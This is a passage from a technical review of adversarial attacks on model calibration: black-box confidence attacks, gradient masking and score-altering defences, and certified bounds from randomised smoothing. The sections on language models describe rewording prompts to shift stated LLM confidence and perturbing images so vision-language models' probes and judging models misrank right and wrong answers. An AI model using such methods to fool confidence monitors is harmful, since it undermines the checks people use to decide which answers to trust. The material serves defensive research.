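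Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 0.90, lowering the ResNet-50's confidence by ten points took 9 queries on average, and raising it by the same amount took 37. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884 queries.

A white-box version was often weaker than the black-box one, which is unusual. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet-50's ECE to 0.187 under maximum miscalibration, while the black-box version raised it to 0.606. Following the gradient tends to change the predicted class, so Obadinma and colleagues randomly discarded most of each update when lowering the confidence. The weak result is therefore better evidence about this implementation than about what an attacker with full access could do.

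### How the bins move

In an invented example of how maximum miscalibration affects the bins, a classifier makes 100 predictions across ten classes and gets 80 right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated before the attack.

| | Predictions | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, upper bin | 60 | 0.90 | 54 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Before, lower bin | 40 | 0.65 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 |
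| After, upper bin | 20 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| After, lower bin | 80 | 0.50 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The ECE rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.60. Before the attack, a rule that accepts predictions with confidence above 0.8 accepts 60 predictions, 54 of them right. After the attack, it accepts 20, all of them wrong.

Obadinma and colleagues prove that the ECE can be at most $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. At that maximum, every wrong prediction has a confidence of 1 and every right one has a confidence of $1/K$, the lowest the top class can have. In the example, the maximum is 1 − 0.8/10 = 0.92. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it is 0.99, far above the 0.606 the attack reached.

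They attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts, but the stopping rule also contributes. The attack on a correct prediction ends once the top two classes are nearly tied. If all the other classes have scores near zero, confidence is about 0.50 at that point, and the attack stops there instead of continuing toward $1/K$.

Even so, the attack largely reversed the ranking on CIFAR-100. The ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. After the attack, the ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.502 and an ECE of 0.606, so its confidence must have averaged at most about 0.44 on right predictions and more than 0.9 on wrong ones.

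A complete reversal destroys no information. In the example, a calibrator that maps 0.50 to 1 and 0.99 to 0 would make the scores perfect again, but it would be badly wrong on clean inputs. The random attack loses information because a confidence drawn at random is unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

Attacks built for one model also affected others, but did not always preserve their answers. Obadinma and colleagues built underconfidence attacks against the transformer and applied them to the averaged predictions of a transformer and a ResNet-50. The white-box version lowered the pair's average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637 but raised its ECE only from 0.028 to 0.048. Average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE, so the pair's accuracy must also have fallen, to below 70%, which is why the pair stayed fairly well calibrated.

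### Detection and defence

Detectors of adversarial inputs were worse at catching calibration attacks than attacks that change the answer. A detector based on frequency patterns separated clean CIFAR-100 images from ordinary black-box attacks with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was 0.71 for the underconfidence version and 0.52, hardly better than guessing, for the overconfidence version. Detection still worked well in some settings, such as traffic signs, where the same detector had an AUC of at least 0.95 against every white-box calibration attack that Obadinma and colleagues tested.

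They also compared defences against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives results for the ResNet-50.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, clean ECE | CIFAR-100, attacked ECE | Traffic signs, clean ECE | Traffic signs, attacked ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.019 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.019 | 0.396 |
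| Spline calibrator | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.018 | 0.129 |
| Temperature predicted for each image | 88.0% | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.028 | 0.468 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.017 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| Confidence compression | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.019 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images but gave no protection when they were attacked. The spline calibrator did worst of all on attacked CIFAR-100 images but fairly well on attacked traffic signs. For the third calibrator, Obadinma and colleagues fitted separate temperatures to clean images, underconfidence attacks and overconfidence attacks, then trained a regression to predict the right temperature from the network's internal features. This calibrator made calibration worse on clean images and helped little under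 attack, apparently because the features did not indicate which attack had taken place.

Adversarial training helped more, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nine points. Three much more robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard had an ECE of only 0.21 to 0.25 under attack. However, their accuracy was only 62 to 69%, and their ECE was already 0.14 to 0.19 on clean images.

Calibration attack adversarial training, Obadinma and colleagues' own variant, uses the white-box attack to make one underconfident and one overconfident version of every training image, then trains the network only on these versions, with their true labels. It reduced accuracy less than standard adversarial training did, but also gave less protection, possibly because the white-box attack used for training was much weaker than the black-box attack used for testing.

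Their other defence, compression scaling, divides the confidence range into 15 equal bins and rescales each input's logits so that its confidence lands in the top three or four. With three bins, the new range runs from 0.8 to 1. If the map is linear, a confidence of 0.50 becomes 0.90. Accuracy doesn't fall, and the ECE on clean data was about the same as without a defence. On attacked CIFAR-100 images, the ECE fell from 0.606 to 0.218 for the ResNet-50, and from 0.616 to 0.137 for the transformer.

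Compression improves only calibration. In the invented example, it raises confidences of 0.50 to 0.90 and confidences of 0.99 to 0.998. The ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.28, but all the wrong predictions still rank above all the right ones. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that users of compressed scores could still discard the predictions with the lowest confidence. That works only if the attack preserves the ranking, which it mostly didn't on CIFAR-100.

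None of these tests used an attack designed against a particular defence. The black-box attack adapts somewhat to a retrained network, because it searches using that network's scores. Against compression, it probably searched using the uncompressed scores, because it needed about as many queries as against the undefended network, and compressed scores could never have met its stopping rule for correct predictions. Knowing about the compression might not help an attacker much, since whatever lowers the original confidence also lowers the compressed confidence. The defenders, however, knew the attack and chose the number of bins that gave the smallest error under it.

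Post-processing that misleads attackers who search by querying the model also did well in the comparison. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the attacker alters the connections between nodes. *CalCErt* (2026) seeks provable bounds on how much such attacks can worsen calibration in medical image classification.

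### Confidence stated in words

Many language models do not show users their internal scores, so people ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, as in "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how easily an attacker can lower this number. Some attacks make small changes to the wording of the question, the instructions or the worked example, and others add text to the instructions. They tested mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, on three sets of questions, including medical ones.

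Two attacks on the wording of the question lowered the stated confidence by averages of 6 and 8 percentage points. They succeeded on 29% and 43% of the questions, and confidence fell by about 18 points on those questions. In smaller tests, confidence also fell in two larger models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, by averages of 4 to 7 points.

How far confidence fell depended heavily on how the model was asked to report it. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell only from 96.3% to 95.6% when it gave an answer and a confidence score, but from 85.2% to 71.1% when it also had to rate each step of its reasoning. Attack text added to the instructions lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10 points on average and by almost 30 in the worst case, while random words lowered it by 0.3 points.

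These attacks often changed the answer too. The two attacks on the question changed 22% and 42% of the answers that had been right, and even more of those that had been wrong. The falls in confidence are therefore harder to interpret than in the image experiments. If rewording a question makes a model give a worse answer, or makes the question less clear, lower confidence may be appropriate. The results show that stated confidence depends on wording that should not matter, but they do not show that an attacker can control it separately from the answer. Obadinma and Zhu also found that most of the common defences had little effect or made matters worse.

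### Models that answer questions about images

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The attacker has full access to the model but may alter only the image, by at most 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel, and the model's answer must stay the same, character for character. The researchers checked this by saving every altered image as an ordinary image file and running the model on it again.

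The study measured confidence in seven ways, using 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each model on each of three question sets. The measures included the probabilities of the words in the answer and probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The typical AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images, and at most 0.09 under attack. The attack pushed the AUC below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure.

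For those results, the attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker without that knowledge can assume that high-confidence answers are right and low-confidence ones are wrong, then lower the confidence of the first group and raise that of the second. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this for two of the seven readings, and the AUC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. The damage is smaller because the attacker misjudges answers whenever the model's confidence is misleading. For example, fully reversing a ranking with an AUC of 0.78 gives 0.22 rather than 0.

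To measure the effect on decisions, they set up a filter that accepts 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Accepting every answer would have given 50%, because half of the test answers were right. When they adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong, an attack aimed directly at the filter made it worse than no filter in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

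Training probes on attacked images improved their performance under attack but worsened it on clean images. With the lightest training, a probe for one model had an AUC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUC under attack to 0.385 but lowered the clean AUC to 0.629. The best AUC of any probe under attack was 0.536. The probes used activations from an unchanged model, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining the model would help.

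A separate model that judges the answers was harder to attack, as long as the attacker could not access it. The table gives its average AUC over 12 pairs of answering and judging models.

| Attacker's access to the judging model | AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, attack aimed at the answering model | 0.571 |
| Can see its decisions | 0.601 |
| Can see its scores | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

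An attacker who saw only the judge's decisions did no better than one with no access, but one who saw its scores could push the AUC below 0.5. Keeping the scores private therefore offers some protection, although even on clean images these judges were worse at detecting wrong answers than the answering model's own confidence.

The threat is narrower than it appears from the results for attackers with full access to the model. The attacker must compute a new perturbation for every image, and perturbations made for one model did not work on others. Strong JPEG compression cut the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. Longer answers also helped in some cases. With answers of roughly 25 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), two kinds of probe kept an AUC of about 0.6 under attack on two of the four models, but confidence based on word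 probabilities collapsed on all four. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no property of the models that explains the difference.

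## Robustness that disappears when the scores are rescaled

Most attacks that try to cause a wrong answer also rely on the scores. They look for small changes to the input that lower the score of the predicted class, then build on them. If such changes no longer affect the scores, the attack fails, even though a small change that fools the model may still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, because many attacks follow the gradient of the scores.

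### How a temperature hides the boundary

Suppose a two-class text classifier gives a film review the logits (2, 0), and replacing one word changes them to (1.8, 0). This moves the review a tenth of the way to the decision boundary, where the logits are equal. The temperature determines how much of this change an attacker can see.

| Temperature | Score before | Score after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
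| 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.999999985 | 0.000000013 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.858 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.5050 | 0.5045 | 0.0005 |

Networks often compute in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. Both scores in the first row then round to exactly 1, and the attack sees no difference at all. For a gap $d$ between the two logits, the slope of the score $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial d} = \frac{s(1-s)}{T}$$

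At a very low temperature $s(1-s)$ approaches zero, and at a very high one dividing by $T$ makes the slope small. The predicted class changes only when $d$ changes sign, which doesn't depend on $T$. An adversarial input that causes a misclassification at one temperature therefore causes it at every temperature.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes an early case. Defensive distillation trained a network at a high temperature $T$ and ran it at temperature 1, which made the logits $T$ times larger and caused the gradients to vanish. Dividing the logits by $T$ during the attack restored the gradients, and the network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

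### Overconfident text classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced the same effect in text classifiers, both deliberately and by accident. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To miscalibrate it deliberately, they divided its logits by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% and left its accuracy at 89.0%.

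The accidental case came from DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that rescales the gradient to the same length at every step. The trained model's average confidence was 99.97%. When Raina and colleagues instead shortened only unusually long gradients, confidence fell to 97.2%. Adding the rescaling to ordinary training, without any adversarial examples, raised confidence to 99.96%. This is probably because rescaling gives batches the model already classifies correctly as much influence as batches with errors, so training keeps pushing the scores towards 1.

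To test whether the models were really robust, Raina and colleagues readjusted the temperature:

1. Fit a temperature to labelled validation examples, as in ordinary temperature scaling.
2. Attack a copy of the model whose logits are divided by this temperature.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original model and count its correct answers.

The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly under three attacks, before and after this readjustment. BAE and TextFooler replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. "PGD" is adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal representation of the words.

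| Training | BAE, before | BAE, after | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, very low temperature in use | 37.7 | 31.4 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 33.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| DDi-AT | 39.2 | 31.8 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
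| PGD, rescaled gradients | 39.9 | 33.7 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |

DDi-AT seemed three times as robust against TextFooler as ordinary training, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the scores were rescaled. Adversarial training without gradient rescaling gave much smaller gains, but these remained after the scores were rescaled.

Gradient masking can also make the worse of two models look better. Against PWWS, another word-replacement attack, one version of DDi-AT scored 61.1% before readjustment and 23.1% after. A version trained with a longer search for perturbations scored 31.7% before and 29.9% after.

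The attacks failed because they targeted the wrong words. TextFooler and PWWS first rank a text's words by their influence on the score, and the rankings for the ordinary and the overconfident model correlated at only 0.28 to 0.29 on average. With two classes, changing the temperature can't reorder scores in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably caused much of the disagreement.

Readjustment was harder for an underconfident model, whose scores were all close to 50%. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%, and fitting a temperature reduced this only to 31.5%. The fit failed, with average confidence still at 50.00004% afterwards, probably because the flat scores had also left the fitting procedure without a usable gradient. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack was most effective reduced accuracy to 22.0%, but required many more attack runs.

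Undoing the scaling requires the logits, or scores precise enough to recover them. An attacker who receives only a rounded score of 1 can't do this, but can attack another model and reuse the texts that fool it. Texts that fooled the ordinary model reduced DDi-AT's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 66.7% to 48.5%, still well above the 22.9% measured after readjustment.

Image classifiers trained with extra weight on hard examples have had similar problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that one such method had gradient masking that was hard to detect unless the attacker scaled the logits. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares several such methods and finds that almost all did better than standard adversarial training against a common gradient-based attack, but worse against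 the strongest of a set of different attacks.

### A real gain from the training temperature

Raina and colleagues also tried a high temperature during training, which changes what the model learns. Dividing the logits by 200 brings the scores close together, so training can lower the loss only by pushing the logits far apart. For the film reviews, this raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 21.1% to 35.2% after readjustment and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by one point. Before readjustment, accuracy under attack had seemed to be 67.2%, so readjustment still removed most of the apparent gain.

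The size of the real gain varied between datasets, and sometimes it was a loss. All values are percentages correct after readjustment.

| Data | Training temperature | TextFooler, at temperature 1 | TextFooler, raised temperature | DeepWordBug, at temperature 1 | DeepWordBug, raised temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 200 | 18.8 | 26.8 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| Questions and possible answers | 100 | 20.7 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 21.6 |
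| Paraphrases | 10 | 38.8 | 43.9 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Paraphrases | 50 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| News topics | 20 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| News topics, about a tenth of the training data | 20 | 32.3 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 45.7 |

The differences for paraphrases are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence either way. The news results suggest that the method helps when training data are scarce, but Raina and colleagues do not establish the cause.

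They suggest that the larger distance between the logits makes the predicted class harder to change. This explanation is incomplete because the distance has to grow relative to the model's sensitivity to input changes, as in Lipschitz scaling training. They did not measure the ratio of distance to sensitivity.

### Misleading an attacker who sees only scores

Raina and colleagues treat masked scores as a fault in the evaluation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, use them to defend image classifiers that outsiders can only query. The usual attack in this setting makes a random change to the image and keeps it if the gap between the two highest logits shrinks. The defence, AAA, alters the reported scores so that this gap mostly grows when the real one shrinks.

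AAA divides the possible gaps into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the direction inside each one. If $l$ is the real gap and $m$ the middle of its interval, the linear version aims to report

$$l' = m - (l - m)$$

With $\tau = 6$, the first interval runs from 0 to 6, and its midpoint is 3. A real gap of 5 is reported as 1, and a real gap of 4 is reported as 2. An attacker who reduces the real gap from 5 to 4 sees the reported gap rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The reported gap stays positive, so the predicted class does not change.

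A second goal is to keep the confidence close to the value temperature scaling would give. AAA adjusts the logits in 100 small steps to minimise the error in the reported gap plus five times the error in the confidence. The two goals can conflict, so the result has to be a compromise. For example, with ten classes, a gap of 5 implies a confidence of at least 0.94, while a gap of 1 allows at most 0.73.

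The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network when no pixel may change by more than 8/255. The last two columns give accuracy under Square Attack, which searches by changing random squares of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ECE | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 3.5% | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 11.0% | 78.3% | 67.4% |
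| AAA, linear | 94.8% | 2.5% | 81.4% | 80.6% |

AAA also lowered the ECE of two ImageNet networks by about one percentage point. The baseline networks were uncalibrated, so this doesn't show that AAA calibrates better than temperature scaling alone. Chen and colleagues don't report whether confidence still ranks correct predictions above errors, and reversing the gaps could damage that ranking.

An attacker who suspects the trick can search in the opposite direction. In Chen and colleagues' test with 100 queries, this lowered the accuracy of the linear version from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a second version that follows a sine wave, so that the reported gap rises in some places and falls in others. Its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.4%.

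In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) also bypassed the sine version by switching direction whenever the search stopped making progress. They proposed a successor, DLD, that jumps between a rising and a falling line in narrow strips. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network originally classified correctly, after at most 2,500 queries, with each pixel changed by no more than 0.05. The annealing attack sometimes accepts a change that seems to make things worse.

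| Defence | Standard attack | Switching direction | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| DLD | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

DLD has the best worst case, but annealing is a weak attack that left even the undefended network 58.1% accurate. An attacker who knows DLD's formula could probably do far better. For a real gap of 5 with the settings used here, DLD outputs either 1.8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3 or 1.8 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.3. Anyone who knows the three constants can work backwards from either value to 5, because within this interval the first line never goes below 1.8 and the second never goes above it. Fu and colleagues write that the attacker can't tell which line applies, but they tested no attack that does this calculation.

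### Whether this counts as robustness

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness and offers no protection against attackers who have the weights, transfer perturbations from another model, or use only the predicted labels. They argue that it is still useful in practice because outsiders can often only query a model, don't know which defence it uses, and need far more queries to attack using labels alone. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, a label-only attack with 2,500 queries left accuracy at 94.1% for perturbations of Euclidean length 1.5, whereas Square Attack reduced it to 0.3%.

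At a length of 2.5, however, the label-only attack reduced accuracy to 10.4%. AAA leaves almost all labels unchanged, so the same perturbed images would fool the defended network. The defended network's accuracy at this length is therefore about 10% at most, far below the 63.5% measured with Square Attack.

An attacker who has the weights can remove the last step and attack the original logits, and one who doesn't can still build a copy of the model. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, describe an attacker who labels images by querying the defended model, trains a new model on those labels and attacks that. AAA does not change the labels such a copy learns from. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine other defences against attackers without access to the weights, and seven improved security by less than 25 percentage points over no defence.

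AAA is best described as a restriction on what outsiders can learn from the scores. This can be useful, as it was for the judging models whose scores an attacker couldn't see. But it makes AAA more naturally compared with a service that returns only labels or coarsely rounded scores than with adversarial training, which changes the decision boundary. Returning only labels would block score-based attacks completely, so the argument for AAA depends on users needing detailed scores. It would be misleading to call AAA's accuracy under Square Attack "robust accuracy" without naming the attack.

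### Checks for a robustness claim

A claim that a transformation of scores makes a model more robust should pass these checks:

1. **Compare the predicted classes with and without the transformation.** If they agree on every input, the transformation has removed no adversarial examples, and any gain comes from obstructing the search. Some calibrators do move decisions. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, found that calibrators fitted to 200 to 264 examples could make similarly accurate credit models disagree more often about applicants, though the study involved no perturbed inputs.
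2. **Attack a version without the obstruction.** For a temperature, this means trying a wide range of values and checking that any fitted value really changed the confidence. For other transformations, the attacker can use the original logits or a smooth substitute, as Bai and colleagues did for MixedNUTS. In each case, the resulting inputs have to fool the real system.
3. **Use a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.** *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, divides the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and third. For (4, 2, 0), the result is 0.5 at every temperature. With only two classes there is no third logit, so this check would not have helped with the film reviews.
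4. **Run attacks that don't need the scores.** These include label-only attacks and perturbations made for another model. If they succeed where a gradient-based attack with full access fails, the gradients are probably masked.
5. **Let the attacker process the outputs.** Reversing a known formula costs no queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) makes the same point about defences that alter a model's answers to stop others from training copies on them. Simply deleting repetitions from the collected answers recovered much of the accuracy that one such defence had seemed to take from the copies.
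6. **Increase the attacker's budget.** Accuracy should keep falling with more queries and larger perturbations. AAA's fell by less than one point between 100 and 2,500 queries, a sign that the search was stuck.
7. **State the threat model.** For score-based queries, it should include the number of queries and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

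## Guarantees for scores and prediction sets under attack

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so some methods provide a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation of a stated kind and size can change the model's output by more than a stated amount. Lipschitz scaling training produces certificates for the predicted class, but it needs a specially trained network. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier and bounds the scores as well as certifying the predicted class.

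### Averaging over noise

Smoothing replaces a network's score with its average score over many noisy copies of the input. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value. If $f_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$, the smoothed score is

$$\bar f_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_k(x+\delta)\right], \quad \delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes smoothing as a post-processing step that reduces local variation. A network may give two nearby inputs very different scores, but the noisy copies of those inputs largely overlap, so their average scores must be similar.

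The bound comes from considering the worst possible network. Suppose the smoothed score at $x$ is $z$, and an attacker may move the input by a distance $R$. Of all functions with values between 0 and 1 that average to $z$ around $x$, the one whose average can drop the most equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. That boundary lies at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(z)$ from $x$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Moving straight towards the boundary shortens the distance by $R$. For every perturbation $\gamma$ of Euclidean length at most $R$, therefore,

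$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le \bar f_k(x+\gamma) \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, a score of $z = 0.9$ and an attack radius of $R = 0.25$, we have $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $R/\sigma = 0.5$. The score therefore stays between $\Phi(0.78) = 0.78$ and $\Phi(1.78) = 0.96$ whatever the attacker does within that radius. With two classes, the predicted class cannot change until the radius reaches 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, where the lower limit falls to 0.5.

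The same bound also guarantees the order of some pairs of scores. With these values of $\sigma$ and $R$, a score of 0.95 cannot fall below 0.87 and a score of 0.70 cannot rise above 0.85, so no attack within the radius can reverse their order. The bound does not guarantee the order of scores of 0.90 and 0.80.

Practitioners cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from a finite sample of noisy copies and widen the bounds to allow for sampling error. The certificate then holds with high probability, such as 99.9%. The network also has to classify noisy images well, which usually requires training it with the same noise. More noise tightens the bounds, because $R/\sigma$ gets smaller, but it also hides detail and lowers accuracy.

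Certified radii are small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can create a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 0.25, or even 1, does not cover all such perturbations. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that certificates usually don't cover rotating or shifting an image either.

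They also object to treating a certificate as evidence that an input is safe. If someone has already altered the image, smoothing may certify the wrong class, because the certificate only shows that the predicted class is stable near the image the system received. A classifier that always gives the same class a score of 0.75 gets a certificate for every input, however often it is wrong. Publishing certificates can also help attackers by showing them which perturbations are not worth trying, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to them.

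When a certificate starts from a clean test image with a known label, the developer already knows that the image hasn't been altered. The certificate covers every image an attacker could make from it within the radius, so the developer can measure how bad the classifier's calibration could become under attack.

### The worst-case Brier score

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) turns the score bounds for individual images into bounds on calibration. Certifying the class alone does not stop calibration attacks. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, these attacks raised the ECE of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 0.037 to 0.472 and of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 0.090 to 0.135.

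Their version of the Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness $c_n$ is 1 if prediction $n$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. They include only predictions whose class cannot change within the radius, so an attacker can move the confidence but not $c_n$. Let $l_n$ and $u_n$ be the lowest and highest confidence the attacker can reach. The worst case for a right prediction is $l_n$, and for a wrong one it is $u_n$. Since the attacker perturbs each image separately, all the worst cases can occur together:

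$$\text{worst-case Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[c_n(1-l_n)^2 + (1-c_n)\,u_n^2\right]$$

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets nine right. Its Brier score is 0.09. With the bounds of 0.78 and 0.96 from the example above, the worst-case score is 0.9 × 0.22² + 0.1 × 0.96² ≈ 0.136.

Emde and colleagues computed this for CIFAR-10 and for 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. With little noise, the worst-case Brier score at a radius of 0.25 was about twice the score on clean images. With more noise, it was less than 50% above the clean score, but the clean score was itself worse.

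### The worst-case calibration error

The worst-case ECE is harder to find because a change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Lowering confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones as far as possible may put both kinds in the same bin, where their errors cancel.

The attack that most increases the Brier score may not be the one that most increases the ECE. In an invented example with bins of width 0.2, the attacker can move the confidence of one right prediction between 0.62 and 0.85, and that of one wrong prediction between 0.55 and 0.68. The Brier score is highest, at 0.30, when the right prediction has a confidence of 0.62 and the wrong one 0.68. Both then fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 50%, so the ECE is only 0.15. If the attacker instead lowers the wrong prediction's confidence to just under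 0.60, that prediction moves to the bin below. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two bins are then 0.38 and 0.60, so the ECE rises to 0.49, while the Brier score falls to 0.25.

Finding the maximum therefore means choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction at once. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable $a_{n,m}$ is 1 if prediction $n$ goes into bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_{n,m}$ is its confidence there. The program maximises

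$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\left|\sum_{n} a_{n,m}\,(c_n - z_{n,m})\right|$$

Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin and the certified interval. Trying all combinations is impossible for thousands of predictions, so Emde and colleagues first allow a prediction to be split across bins, then gradually enforce the one-bin requirement. This takes less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins. It found ECE values up to about 0.2 higher than those found by gradient ascent on a smooth approximation of the ECE.

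The result is a very bad case but not provably the worst one, so Emde and colleagues call it an approximate certificate. Their Brier bound limits how far it can fall below the true maximum. The ECE cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and correctness, which cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 1, the program found an ECE of 0.646, and the square root of the worst-case Brier score is 0.682. The largest ECE that the score bounds permit must lie between these two values. At a radius of 0.05 the range is much wider, from 0.223 to 0.509.

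The worst-case ECE grows quickly with the radius. For an ImageNet network with $\sigma = 1$, its approximate value was 0.13 at a radius of 0.05, 0.38 at a radius of 1 and 0.81 at a radius of 3. The values at larger radii cover fewer test images, because the calculation excludes images without a certified class. The network was certifiably right on 43% of images at the smallest radius and 22% at the largest.

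### Training against the worst case

Adversarial calibration training tries to lower these worst cases. It starts from a network that has already had adversarial training for use with smoothing, and repeats two steps:

1. For a batch of training images, search for perturbations within a length limit that maximise either the Brier score or the approximate ECE of the smoothed network.
2. Train the network on the perturbed images with their true labels, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

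The ECE version uses batches of 2,048 images instead of 256, because ECE is computed over a group of predictions. Searching for ECE perturbations takes only about 3% longer than the search in standard adversarial training.

Certified accuracy is the share of images on which the prediction is right and cannot change within a given radius. For each radius in the table, Emde and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 networks whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the highest and reported the lowest approximate worst-case ECE among them.

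| Radius | Certified accuracy | Standard adversarial training | Standard, trained further | Trained on Brier attacks | Trained on ECE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83 to 86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74 to 78% | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56 to 59% | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35 to 38% | 0.564 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

The fairest comparison is with networks that received the same amount of extra standard training. Extra training alone accounts for half of the improvement at a radius of 1 and for most of it at smaller radii. Only the ECE attacks at a radius of 1 give a clear gain beyond that of extra training.

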